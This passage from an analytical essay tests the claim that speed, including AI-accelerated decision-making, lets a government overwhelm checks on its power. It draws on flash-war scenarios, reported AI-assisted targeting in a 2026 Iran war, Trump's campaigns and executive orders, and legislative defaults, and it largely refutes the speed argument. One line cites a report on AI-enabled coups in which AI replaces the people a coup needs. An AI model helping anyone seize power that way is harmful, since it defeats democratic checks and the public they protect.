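Human reviewers need time to catch most such errors, so a force probably cannot have both genuine human review and a decision cycle close to zero. It could have both only if people settled the difficult questions in advance and the machine just had to follow their answers.

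### Automated forces on both sides

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, warns of a different danger, which he calls a "flash war" between automated forces. One system might classify a movement as an attack and fire, the other would fire back, and the exchange could escalate before any commander realized it had begun.

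His model is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices fell by almost a tenth that afternoon, much of it within minutes, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Prices began to climb after a futures exchange in Chicago stopped trading in one contract for five seconds, and they recovered most of the loss. Two armies at war have no equivalent authority that can call a halt.

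No war has started this way, and governments have strong reasons to keep people in charge of any decision that could start one. The analogy with trading is also limited, because a missile strike, unlike a share sale, can't be undone. Scharre's scenario still bears on the claim that speed brings victory, because Allen and Husain assumed that an attacker who decides faster will also control what happens next, and in a flash war neither side does.

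### The opening of the Iran war

The closest thing to a test came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They launched almost 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, according to a Guardian report reposted as *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*. That is about one every 48 seconds. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) also estimates 900 strikes, while Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* cites an unnamed "recent analysis" for a similar number of sorties.

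General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign had hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites experts who put this at roughly twice the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003.

Software played a substantial part in the attack on Iran. The Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from satellites and other sources, with Anthropic's AI model Claude working inside it. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the two together proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, then helped to assess the damage afterwards. These details came from unnamed sources, but senior US officials confirmed the general picture. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War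 on Iran* (Klare, 2026), they said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that AI let leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

It is harder to tell how much of the scale was due to AI. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, told Angelo that strikes of that speed and volume would have been almost impossible without it. But CENTCOM, Cooper's headquarters, also described the largest concentration of American firepower in the region in a generation, and more aircraft and missiles can hit more targets whatever software they use. Sentinel Assam reports that Caine called the attack the result of "months and in some cases years" of planning, which is one reason the opening day was fast.

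The same is true of the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israeli missiles hit his compound in central Tehran while senior commanders were meeting there. Forces News' *One thousand five hundred strikes in 24 hours* cites a Financial Times report that Israeli spies had hacked street cameras to study the area. The defence minister, the chief of the general staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guard, which answers directly to the supreme leader, also died on that first day. Because most of the strikes on leaders in Iraq had missed, it was unclear until this attack what happens when one succeeds.

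None of these accounts describes machines choosing and attacking targets without people, so the opening was not hyperwar by Allen and Husain's definition. It came much closer to Warden's definition, a prepared blow against many important points at once. In remarks quoted by the Washington Post and carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, Scharre described the change as preparing packages of targets at machine speed, meaning faster than a person could review each step. He added that AI makes mistakes and that people must check its output when lives depend on it.

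On the same day, a missile strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard base. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes a Washington Post report that the school was on a US target list. Citing several media reports, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, attributes the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot say how much each factor contributed. An old database entry can also mislead a human planner. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which copies existing practice can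 "speed up that type of error".

### What happened to the Iranian state

Iran fired back within hours. CENTCOM said its forces had defended themselves against hundreds of missiles and drones, and at first it reported no American casualties. On 1 March an undetected drone struck an operations centre in Kuwait and killed six US soldiers. Army investigators later called the Iranian barrage the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War, according to a CBS News account reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026).

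By itself, this shows only that Iran had not collapsed. A missile crew with a list of American bases can keep launching on old instructions even when the central leadership is paralysed. Better evidence of coordination came over the following days and months. An interim council took over the day after Khamenei's death, and on 8 March his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The government went on to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war, and to negotiate through Qatar with its own seven-step proposal.

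Donald Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had called on Iranians to take over their government once the bombing had crippled it, but no takeover happened. The attack disabled the top of the chain of command, but the lower levels kept working and no army invaded to exploit the confusion, so the state had time to appoint replacements. The Revolutionary Guard had also reorganised itself years earlier into provincial commands that could fight on if they lost contact with Tehran. This probably helped, though it is not clear how much.

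The bombing did a great deal of damage. US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Cooper maintained that they had achieved their military objectives by degrading Iran's power to threaten the region. One of the Washington Post's sources credited AI with reducing Iran's ability to strike back. Without the campaign, Iran's fire might have been much heavier. But the average was about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's rate, and by July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. By then, selecting targets faster was of little further use. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

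Iran did not need to be fast to close the strait. Like the bridge in the river example, the closure remained useful however many times the attacker had moved since. The United States responded with a slow weapon of its own, a naval blockade of Iranian ports. According to the Russian magazine Expert, the blockade began on 13 April and paused from 18 June to 13 July while the two sides tried to reach an agreement. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to the Republican defeats in the midterm elections of 3 November.

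On 1 December Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement, and Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to stop everyone else's oil exports if Iran could not export its own. The Strait of Hormuz was by then partly open. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* puts Gulf producers' exports in November at about 80 per cent of their pre-war level, with two-thirds of the shipments passing through the strait in convoys under American protection. Iranian consumer prices were 88.7 per cent higher in October than a year before. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that on 3 December Iran claimed another tanker had struck a mine, and the US command said its blockade had turned back 163 ships.

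## How the argument was carried over to politics

Commentators began applying Boyd's loop to American politics in earnest in August 2015, two years before Allen and Husain's article on hyperwar. They wanted to explain how Donald Trump, who had never held office, was beating experienced politicians in the race for the Republican presidential nomination. Ten years later, other writers described his second presidency in similar terms, with the courts, Congress and the civil service in place of rival candidates.

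### Trump's rivals in 2015

In *The William T Sherman of Crazy*, published by the news site Talking Points Memo on 27 August 2015, the site's editor, Josh Marshall, compared Trump to Union generals in the American Civil War who abandoned their supply lines so that their armies could move faster. His example was Trump's response to Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. Bush used "anchor babies", an insulting term for children born in the United States to foreign parents, then said he was only quoting others, and then said it was mainly about Asians. Before he had dealt with that mistake, Trump was mocking him for it on Twitter. Marshall argued that Trump wrote his own messages, while every other candidate had a staff that existed largely to prevent mistakes.

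Several readers replied that Boyd offered a tighter explanation, and the next day Marshall published three of their letters in Talking Points Memo's *The Way of the Doofus Warrior*. One reader, a humanitarian worker identified as MW, had used Boyd's methods in advocacy campaigns and thought the ideas "pretty easily transferable across disciplines because they relate to conflict in general". The case for the transfer consisted of this claim and MW's own experience.

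A reader identified as SR explained that campaigns feared gaffes so much that they had added layers of people to vet every statement, which limited how quickly they could respond. A candidate who did without those layers could leave his rivals answering what he had said "three tweet cycles ago". Like the reserve in the river example, their replies arrived after the situation had changed. SR thought reporters had the same problem. A gaffe does most of its damage when the press dwells on it, but Trump would make half a dozen more before the first story ran.

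MW suspected that Trump had picked up Boyd's ideas from business books. Marshall attributed Trump's way of fighting to instinct, and still called it "thoroughly un-theorized" in Talking Points Memo's *Always Attack! Some Thoughts On Politics in a Time of Trumpism* (2023).

The conservative writer Dan McLaughlin published a much longer analysis, *Military Strategist Explains Why Donald Trump Leads*, in The Federalist that December. He credited Trump's ambiguity as well as his speed. Trump had flirted with running for president since the 1980s and might still leave the party to run as an independent, so his rivals hesitated to attack him. They also judged the threat by their own pasts, which is orientation in Boyd's sense. Bush's father had lost the presidency in 1992 in a race that included an independent billionaire, Ross Perot, and McLaughlin thought this made Bush reluctant to provoke another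 one. Speed mattered too, because by the time Bush's staff had worked out an answer to one attack, Trump was attacking from another angle. Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin, had led the polls in Iowa in the first half of the year, but he ran out of money and withdrew soon after Labor Day.

McLaughlin's own figures suggest that free news coverage is a simpler explanation for Trump's lead. By one count in late August, Trump received 78 per cent of CNN's coverage of the Republican campaign. He had spent only $217,000 on advertisements, while Bush had spent $28.9 million. In a field of 17 candidates, many of whom voters hardly knew, that much free coverage might have put him ahead however fast he moved. Ben Carson, a retired surgeon, also rose in the polls that autumn, and Trump's pace did not seem to affect him. McLaughlin's explanation was that Carson took in almost no news from outside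 his favourite sources, so he did not notice Trump's moves and could not be confused by them.

McLaughlin also used Boyd to predict that Trump would fail. He compared Trump to Japan, which overran much of the Pacific in six months with methods it had spent decades preparing, but by early 1942 was in a wider war to which it could not adapt, and which it lost. He argued that Trump had likewise chosen ground he knew, above all television, and took his information from a closed loop in which he heard that he was winning. McLaughlin expected him to stay at 25 to 30 per cent of the vote while the field narrowed and the share needed to win rose. SR had also expected that at some point Trump "blows up". Trump lost the first contest, in Iowa, but went on to win the nomination and the presidency.

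One wrong forecast shows how loosely commentators were using Boyd, though it doesn't refute him. They could explain a candidate's lead by saying he was inside his opponents' loops, and predict his defeat by saying his own loop had closed. If neither can be measured beforehand, the theory fits any outcome, much as Spinney's idea of quickness fitted any winner in war.

### Executive orders as blitzkrieg

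Trump began his second term on 20 January 2025 with a burst of executive orders, written instructions from the president to the executive branch that need no vote in Congress. He signed 26 executive actions on the first day and, according to The Nightly, rejected advice to spread them over the week. The Washington Times (2025) counted 90 orders, memorandums and directives in the first four weeks, more than three times the pace of his first term.

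Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, supplied the military comparison. "When you're winning, it's like blitzkrieg," he told the Washington Post in March. "They're surrendering without a fight." He wanted the administration to keep pounding its opponents so that they could not regroup, which is close to Boyd's idea of tempo. In the same article, excerpted in *Trump Keeps His Opponents Off Balance* (Goddard, 2025), the Post described an effort to "outrun the usual checks on executive power" and opponents too dizzy to know what to fight. The metaphor spread so widely that Heatwave opened *On the Trump Blitzkrieg* by asking whether to keep using it.

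Bannon supported one side, so his account is weak evidence that anyone had collapsed. Davis Hunt, a columnist in Nashville, wrote as a confused observer. In *Speeding through the Loop*, published on 19 February 2025, he complained that the news cycle had "gotten inside my OODA loop", meaning that he could barely keep up with it. He thought the administration's critics were worse off, because they could see events but could not orient themselves. His main example was a local television reporter whose post connected a mid-air collision in Washington with the buyouts that Trump had offered to federal employees. Many readers responded with insults, and the reporter deleted the post. This example does not show that a court or an agency had lost the ability to act.

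Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, had already questioned the strategy in Legal Planet's *Presidential Blitzkrieg*, written two weeks into the term. He granted that the tactics were good. A president who cannot run again loses influence over time, so it makes sense to move early, and the orders may have been more than opponents could answer one by one. But he thought they might also overwhelm the people who had to carry them out. Changing a major regulation takes a lot of staff time, and Trump was trying to cut staff. Aides had drafted many of the orders in haste and left the hard questions to others. The Office of Management and Budget, which had to issue the guidance, had only 500 workers, many of them busy with the budget. This is Kratman's objection, that friction slows the attacker too, applied to politics.

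Farber also expected the rush to produce early defeats in court, which would raise opponents' morale. The administration had already backed down on a freeze of federal grants after opponents sued. He noted that "shock and awe" had also worked in Iraq "for a while". In a New York Times report reprinted by The Star as *Trump’s ‘Flood the Zone’ strategy leaves opponents gasping in outrage* (2025), Representative Gerald Connolly, a senior Democrat, similarly predicted that haste would lead to big mistakes. By mid-2026, MS NOW's commentary *Why Trump’s White House executive order blitz stalled out* had declared that the blitzkrieg was over, largely because of the lawsuits.

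### Winning a campaign and overcoming a constitution

The essays of 2015 and the commentary of 2025 applied the same theory to contests with very different rules. Speed matters in a primary because people vote on fixed dates, and a persuasive answer that comes a week later cannot win their votes. A candidate who falls behind loses donors and withdraws for good, as Walker did. The leader of a crowded field also needs only a fraction of the vote. Marshall wrote at the time that Trump was dominating with 20 to 30 per cent of Republican voters, and added, "A national electorate would be a very different story."

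A president who wants more power than the constitution allows faces opponents who do not drop out, as a candidate's rivals can. A judge who has no time to consider an order in January can rule on it in June, because the order is still in force and still affects the people who sued. Members of Congress who were confused in the spring still have their seats and votes afterward. A candidate's attack is also complete as soon as he posts it, but an order to close an agency only starts a process that many officials have to carry out.

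John Robb, a former Air Force pilot who writes on strategy, saw a break of this kind in Trump's first term. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 295*), he described the 2016 campaign as manoeuvre by a loose online network that confused the establishment by constantly shifting topics. He said the network dispersed once it had put Trump in the White House, and the establishment regained the upper hand. In *The Pursuit of Chaos* (April 2025), Robb credited a revived network with taking over the Republican Party and disrupting its opponents, but asked, "Can it govern?"

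### The full argument

A check is any institution or group that can block or undo a seizure of power, such as a court, a legislature, an agency, an army unit or the public. The argument below assumes that Boyd's theory and the claims about AI both hold in politics.

1. A check works by a decision cycle.
2. The person seizing power, helped by AI, completes each move faster than the check can complete its cycle.
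3. A response that comes after the situation has changed misses.
4. Repeated misses paralyse the check, even though it keeps its legal powers.
5. Nothing that happens later undoes the result.

Therefore speed alone is enough to seize power.

No published text appears to assert all five premises and the conclusion. Different writers have put forward different parts of the argument, and most were not discussing a coup or anything like one.

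MW came close to stating the first premise by treating all conflict as alike, although the letter was about a political campaign. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, comes nearest to stating the second. In an October 2025 lecture, published as *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he argued that AI would concentrate power in the presidency. In an emergency, he said, "Presidential action completes before Congress can react", and military AI creates a "fait accompli before oversight can engage". In his hypothetical example, a foreign system probes the American power grid at 3:47 in the morning, and within three minutes an American system disables the attacker's military networks. An officer hears of it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and the leaders of Congress when the story appears on CNN.

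The scenario is a warning about war powers in which the machine acts too fast for the president and everyone else. She makes no decision, so she has not used speed to get past Congress. Rozenshtein also proposed remedies, such as ending emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed. These would make little sense if he thought speed had already made checks useless.

The claim that late responses miss their target has the most support, though usually in a milder form. In *Trump uses executive orders to expand power* (UConn Digital Journalism, 2026), Dan Barrett, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Connecticut, says judges may strike down an order "possibly after effects have already taken place". Such a ruling comes too late to prevent some of the harm, but it still ends the order.

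Bannon supplied most of the language about paralysis. OPB (2025) quoted an older interview in which he said that the media, which he called the real opposition party, would "never be able to recover" from a constant stream of news. The Independent (2025) reported that the administration's own targets included the judiciary as well as the press. But the intention to throw judges off balance is not evidence that it succeeded.

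The Post made only a qualified claim about permanence, that "some impacts could be irreversible even if courts later intervene". Small Wars Journal's guide *Recognizing the Domestic Use of Irregular Warfare Techniques to Consolidate Executive Power* (2025) comes closest to the conclusion. It states that checks arrive after decisions take effect and that "tempo itself, more than any single order, concentrates power", but it treats tempo as one method among many. The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar relies less on speed than on AI replacing the people whose help a coup needs.

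People who admired the pace of 2025 also credited preparation and staffing. Bannon said the scale and urgency came from "years of people working on this". An official at Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group, praised the administration for having found people to install in every agency.

Together, the first three premises show only that responses miss while the moves keep coming. The person seizing power must stop at some point, if only because he has what he wanted, and a check that still works can then respond to a situation that is no longer changing. This is why the defender's third response succeeded in the river example. The argument therefore needs either a check that can no longer respond or a result that no response can change. Paralysing the courts makes no difference if the result is truly irreversible, and if it is reversible, the courts may recover and undo it, or another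 body or the next government may. So the argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing later undoes the result, which the Post made only with two hedges.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a seizure of power succeeds whenever the checks on it fail to act. Some seizures need a vote, a signature or obedience from other people, who can stop them by doing nothing.

Even if the argument held, speed would be only one route to power, and elected leaders have usually taken a slower one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how, over twenty years, elected leaders in many countries gradually dismantled democracy by centralising power and undercutting checks on it, and finds clear signs that the United States is following the same path under Trump. Slow dismantling might work for the opposite reason to blitzkrieg, because no single step seems worth resisting.

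### Effects that are not tempo

Much of what commentators put down to tempo has other causes, and a check needs different defences against each of them.

A single unexpected move is enough to surprise an opponent. In McLaughlin's account of the 2008 presidential election, John McCain chose Sarah Palin as his running mate so secretly that the Democrats, who had published research on several possible candidates, had nothing on her. She dominated the news for a week after the Republican convention, and McCain drew level in national polls. When the financial crisis broke in September, he surprised everyone again by suspending his campaign to return to Washington. This time he gained nothing, because Barack Obama's team had already judged correctly that the crisis would help them. A plotter who takes a year over his plans can still surprise a legislature. Legislators can guard against that with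 good warning and plans made in advance, without becoming any faster.

Saturation shows up as a backlog. If a tribunal can hear 20 cases a month and receives 60, its backlog grows by 40 cases a month, however quickly it decides any one case. After a year the backlog is 480 cases, and if the tribunal hears them in order of arrival, a new case waits two years. Writing each judgment in a day instead of a week would shorten the queue only if it also freed time to hear more cases.

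A tribunal facing tempo alone might receive only five cases a month and have time to spare, yet find each time that a new order has replaced the one it is about to rule on. The saturated tribunal could take the 20 most serious cases first, or two more tribunals of the same size could share the load so that none fell behind. Neither step would help when orders change before anyone can rule on them.

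The strategy Trump's allies described in 2025 was mostly saturation. "Every day we hit them with three things," Bannon had said in the interview OPB quoted. "They'll bite on one." Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff who prepared many of the orders, believed that Trump's opponents had limited bandwidth. In Semafor's *Trump blitzes Washington with intentional flurry*, a White House aide said the opponents "can't stop everything". The idea was at least ten years old. In August 2015 Political Wire's *Trump’s Many Moving Targets* quoted the writer Leon Wolf, who compared listening to Trump to watching "a billion targets appear in the sky all at once".

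Opponents responded with the remedies for saturation. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wanted his party to identify which violations it could fight in court. Lee Gelernt, an ACLU lawyer, said the overlapping orders were meant to make his side play "Whac-a-Mole" and that it was prepared to do so. AI could make this harder by letting officials draft orders as fast as they want, although lawyers could also use it to draft challenges.

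Momentum here means a growing expectation that one side will win, which leads others to join it or give in. Speed can create that expectation. Farber thought that the early orders had strengthened Trump's image as a dynamic leader. But the people who give in need not be slow or confused. The Post reported that universities, corporations and law firms had been "cowed into voluntary submission". A law firm can decide within a day whether to fight, and may give in because it expects others to. A visible defeat might weaken the expectation of victory. McLaughlin described Ted Cruz's plan to damage Trump's image as a winner by beating him in Iowa, the first state to vote. Cruz won Iowa, but Trump won New Hampshire about a week later and kept his lead.

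A fait accompli is a change made before others can stop it, which they must then accept or go to the trouble of undoing. It can be done in a single move, though preparing it can take a long time. A developer might spend a year quietly arranging to demolish a protected building and then do it overnight. A court can fine him the next morning, but it cannot bring the building back. The same would be true if the demolition had taken a week and nobody had noticed.

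An executive order usually creates a weaker fait accompli. A later president can overturn it "with the stroke of a pen", as Engelsberg Ideas' *Trump's gamble* puts it, and courts may intervene sooner. Its effects can be harder to reverse than the order itself. If an agency dismisses its specialists and they find other jobs, a ruling in their favour may not bring them back, but the government can still pay to hire and train new ones. The change reaches lock-in, which the argument for a seizure of power requires, only when reversing it would cost more than anyone would pay. Acting quickly may help someone make a change before a court can stop it, but how hard the change is to reverse depends mostly on what was changed.

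## Legislatures and other separate bodies: when silence blocks and when it permits

Most constitutions divide the power to stop a president or prime minister among many bodies, some of which can use it without deciding anything. The argument that speed is enough to seize power instead treats these bodies like a military opponent. It assumes that they decide in one cycle, as a pilot does, and that paralysis can spread through them, as it can through an army with one headquarters.

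### Separate powers

Nobody in the United States could stop Congress, the fifty state governments and the hundreds of federal judges with one order, the way Pétain could stop much of the French army with one broadcast. Each acts under its own powers and needs no permission from the others. In this respect they are more like the insurgent groups in Iraq after 2003 than the French army. A state can sue while Congress is in recess, and a judge can rule while the governors are still working out what has happened.

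A single legislature is more exposed because its members have to meet to act. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 10.29 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Soldiers moved into the capital, and police sealed off the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it, so members climbed the walls to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of them, including some from Yoon's party, voted to end it. India TV's *South Korea reforms martial law powers after assembly blockade crisis* (2025) puts the time from decree to withdrawal at six hours. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests a Blueprint for Constitutional Repair* (Kwak, 2025) gives part of the credit to the crowds outside and the troops' lukewarm response.

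The Assembly could move fast because its members faced one question, most of them already knew their answer, and the constitution set the number of votes they needed. It would still have lost if soldiers had kept 40 of the 190 members outside, because it needed 151 votes. An attacker can use physical force against a legislature however quickly it acts.

### Ten bodies and one party

Suppose ten bodies can each stop a seizure of power, and each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 per cent. If all ten depend on one leader or party, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of stopping the seizure falls to 20 per cent.

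By the same rough arithmetic, if a rapid attack halves each body's chance of blocking it to 10 per cent, there is still a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent bodies will block it. To bring the total down to 20 per cent by speed alone, the attacker would have to cut each body's chance to about 2 per cent. Taking over a party that controls six of the ten would reduce the chance of a block almost as much as halving each body's chance, because it would leave only five independent decisions and a 67 per cent chance of a block.

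These figures hold only if any one body can stop the attempt, and in practice some bodies have more power to do so than others. Bodies can also fail together without a common leader, for instance if an emergency frightens them all at once or they all rely on the same false report. Where several bodies must act together, dividing power makes blocking harder. If two independent chambers must both vote to remove a president, and each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that both do is 4 per cent.

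Party loyalty is the most common reason why legally separate bodies make the same decisions. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that whether Congress checks an American president depends largely on whether his party controls it. Rogers reaches a similar view from many countries in *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, a 2026 report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. The report covers backsliding, an elected government's deliberate weakening of democratic safeguards. Populist parties have mostly kept tight discipline on the issues most important to backsliding, and a coherent opposition has resisted it more reliably than dissenters inside the governing party. But members of Park Geun-hye's own party helped to impeach her in South Korea, and ruling-party defections helped to stop President Olusegun Obasanjo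 of Nigeria from securing a third term.

Congress provided an unusually clear example during the Iran war. On 23 June 2026 the Senate voted 50–48, with four Republicans in favour, for a resolution directing Donald Trump to withdraw American forces, which the House had already passed. It was the first such direction that both chambers had approved since the War Powers Resolution became law in 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The next day Trump berated the Republican defectors at lunch. That night a parallel resolution failed by 47 votes to 50, after one Republican changed sides and another voted "present" (Reason, 2026, *The Senate's Failure To Rein in Trump on Iran*). The war was almost four months old and the senators knew much the same on both days, so pressure from their party's leader explains the reversal better than confusion does.

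### The default

The default is what happens if a check does nothing. When a person seizing power needs a vote, a budget or a certification, a body that does nothing blocks him. When he only needs to avoid a veto, its inaction lets him go ahead. One legislature can have powers of both types. The examples below are American, except for martial law.

| Power | If the legislature does nothing | Effect of silence |
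|---|---|---|
| Passing a budget | Many agencies lose the authority to spend | Blocks |
| Confirming judges and senior officials | The nominee does not get the post | Blocks |
| Authorising a war beyond 60 days | The president must withdraw the forces | Blocks, on paper |
| Approving a request to cancel spending | Agencies must spend the money after 45 days | Blocks, except late in the financial year |
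| Ending a national emergency | The emergency lasts as long as the president renews it | Permits |
| Lifting martial law (South Korea) | Martial law continues | Permits |
| Impeachment | The president stays in office | Permits |

Paralysing an opponent is useful only where the opponent's silence allows an action to go ahead. A president who overwhelmed Congress so thoroughly that it could pass nothing would also lose the budget he needed. In 2016 Senate Republicans defeated Barack Obama's nomination of Merrick Garland to the Supreme Court by holding no hearing or vote for more than nine months. On 6 January 2021 Donald Trump wanted his vice-president, Mike Pence, to reject or delay the count of electoral votes. Delay alone would not have kept Trump in office, because under the Constitution his term ended at noon on 20 January whatever Congress did.

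A legislature's silence doesn't always block a president, because he can look for a substitute for its consent. In the United States, he can fill many vacant posts with acting officials, generally for up to 210 days. When Congress failed to pass a budget in October 2025, the administration paid soldiers with money meant for military research. The effect of silence also differs between countries. In Chile, if Congress has not dealt with the budget within 60 days, the president's proposal takes effect.

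Impeachment is a weak defence against a fast seizure of power because it requires so many people to act. The US House must vote by a majority and the Senate must then convict by two-thirds, while the president keeps all his powers. In South Korea, inaction favours the president only until the National Assembly impeaches him, because he is then suspended until the Constitutional Court rules. The first motion against Yoon failed on 7 December 2024 because most of his party left the chamber, which shows how absence can protect a president. The second passed a week later, suspending him, and the court removed him in April 2025.

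Emergency powers raise the same issue more sharply, because leaders usually claim them when there is least time to argue. Congress can end an American national emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Rozenshtein's proposed expiry dates would instead put the burden of acting on the president and his allies.

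Daily Maverick's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* (2026) describes a stricter version that six South Korean parties proposed after the events of 2024. Their constitutional amendment would void martial law at once if the Assembly rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. If soldiers kept the members out, the Assembly could not approve the decree, and it would expire. An army willing to ignore the law could still carry on, but it could no longer claim to be enforcing a valid order.

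The amendment failed in May 2026 because of another default. It needed 191 votes, two-thirds of the 286 sitting members. *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea* (Son, 2026) reports that the 106 members of the People Power Party, Yoon's former party, stayed away. Only 178 members attended, so the vote was invalid. The two-thirds rule makes it as hard to repair a constitution as to damage one. In July the Assembly's speaker proposed another attempt for 2027.

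A good default is also of little use if the leader controls the body whose consent it requires. Since 2022, El Salvador has been under a state of exception that would lapse if its Legislative Assembly stopped renewing it. President Nayib Bukele's party dominates the Assembly, and Rogers counts at least 43 renewals.

### Running out the clock

A president can also reverse a default. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, he can ask Congress to cancel spending it has already approved, and can freeze the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree in that time, agencies must spend the money, so silence normally defeats the request. But in a pocket rescission, he sends the request with fewer than 45 days left before the money expires, so it can expire during the freeze without Congress acting. Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put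 an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) describes this as the point at which "the default flips".

Trump used a pocket rescission in 2025 on $4.9 billion of foreign aid. On 25 September 2026 he used another on about $810 million, much of it for programmes serving refugees and unaccompanied children. Five days remained in the financial year, and the House was not due back until after the November election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1 billion* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, considers the practice illegal because the duty to make the money available outweighs the permission to freeze it temporarily. The White House budget office and Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* disagree. Litigation continues, and a judge has temporarily delayed the expiry of $56 million.

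The deadline was tight, but the attack was not fast. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, said the budget office must have held the money back for months. Congress also had a year's warning. *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, from The UnPopulist, an outlet critical of Trump, quotes a Politico report that Republican leaders had rejected proposals to extend the life of the cancelled foreign aid and to bar such requests in the last three months of the year. A faster response from Congress would not have helped if its leaders did not want to act.

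The 60-day limit on wars failed in another way. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must end hostilities within 60 days of reporting them unless Congress authorises them, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Congress wrote the rule so that a war would stop even if its members never voted. Trump reported the Iran war on 2 March 2026, which put the limit at 1 May. On that day, while the naval blockade was still in force, he told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" because neither side had fired on the other since a ceasefire on 7 April.

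Members of Congress could not agree on how to count the days. *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval* (Rimmer, 2026) reports that some Republicans left out the ceasefire and others allowed the president the extra 30 days, and that members then went home for a week-long recess. After fighting resumed in July, Senator Thom Tillis restarted the count from 10 July, when he first heard an official call the conflict a war. The rule set a fixed period, but nobody outside the administration had clear authority to say when it began and ended, so the president applied the rule to himself.

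Once the automatic limit had failed, only a majority willing to act could stop the war. In May a House resolution failed on a 212–212 tie. In June both chambers passed a resolution of a type that does not go to the president for signature, and the White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). IBTimes UK's *The Clock Is Ticking* reports that in July the House passed another non-binding measure by 214 votes to 208, while a binding one failed in the Senate by 47 to 49. Trump could have vetoed the binding one if it had passed. The Senate rejected a further resolution on 24 September. Congress had months to decide and voted repeatedly, so slowness does not explain the result. Congress's silence was supposed to block the war but instead allowed it to continue, and opponents never had enough votes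 to change that.

### Hurrying the legislature

A leader who needs a new law or a constitutional amendment wants the legislature to approve it quickly, before opponents can organise. Paralysing the legislature, or acting faster than it can respond, would leave him without the vote he needs.

Rogers describes two ways to hurry a bill. An urgency procedure shortens or skips stages such as consultation, committee study and debate. Ministers can also hand a government bill to an ordinary member of their party, who introduces it as his own. In many parliaments such private members' bills need no public consultation or study of their likely effects.

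Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used both. After winning two-thirds of the seats in 2010, it abolished the rule requiring a four-fifths vote to treat a bill as urgent. In one case, two members proposed changing the freedom of information law and asked for urgent treatment the next day. A committee considered the request for 12 minutes, and the chamber accepted it two hours later. Members then had three hours to propose amendments, all of which the committee rejected in under five minutes. The chamber allotted 64 minutes to the debate that night and passed the bill the following morning, less than 48 hours after its introduction.

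This does not appear to have been an isolated case. Private bills from majority members made up 12 per cent of the laws adopted in Hungary from 2002 to 2006 and 31 per cent from 2010 to 2014. Opposition proposals passed less often, with parliament adopting 15 of 236 in the term that ended in 2010 and 3 of 533 in the next.

In Poland, the Law and Justice party took power in 2015 without a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution, and relied on ordinary laws. In its first full year, private members' bills made up over 40 per cent of those introduced, against 15 and 13 per cent in the two previous terms. Some committee speeches were limited to 30 seconds. Rogers also cites a fall in the average time from a bill's publication to the president's signature, from 87 days to 19. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the first figure covers a full year and the second covers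 only the first four months of a new term, which leaves out any bill that took longer.

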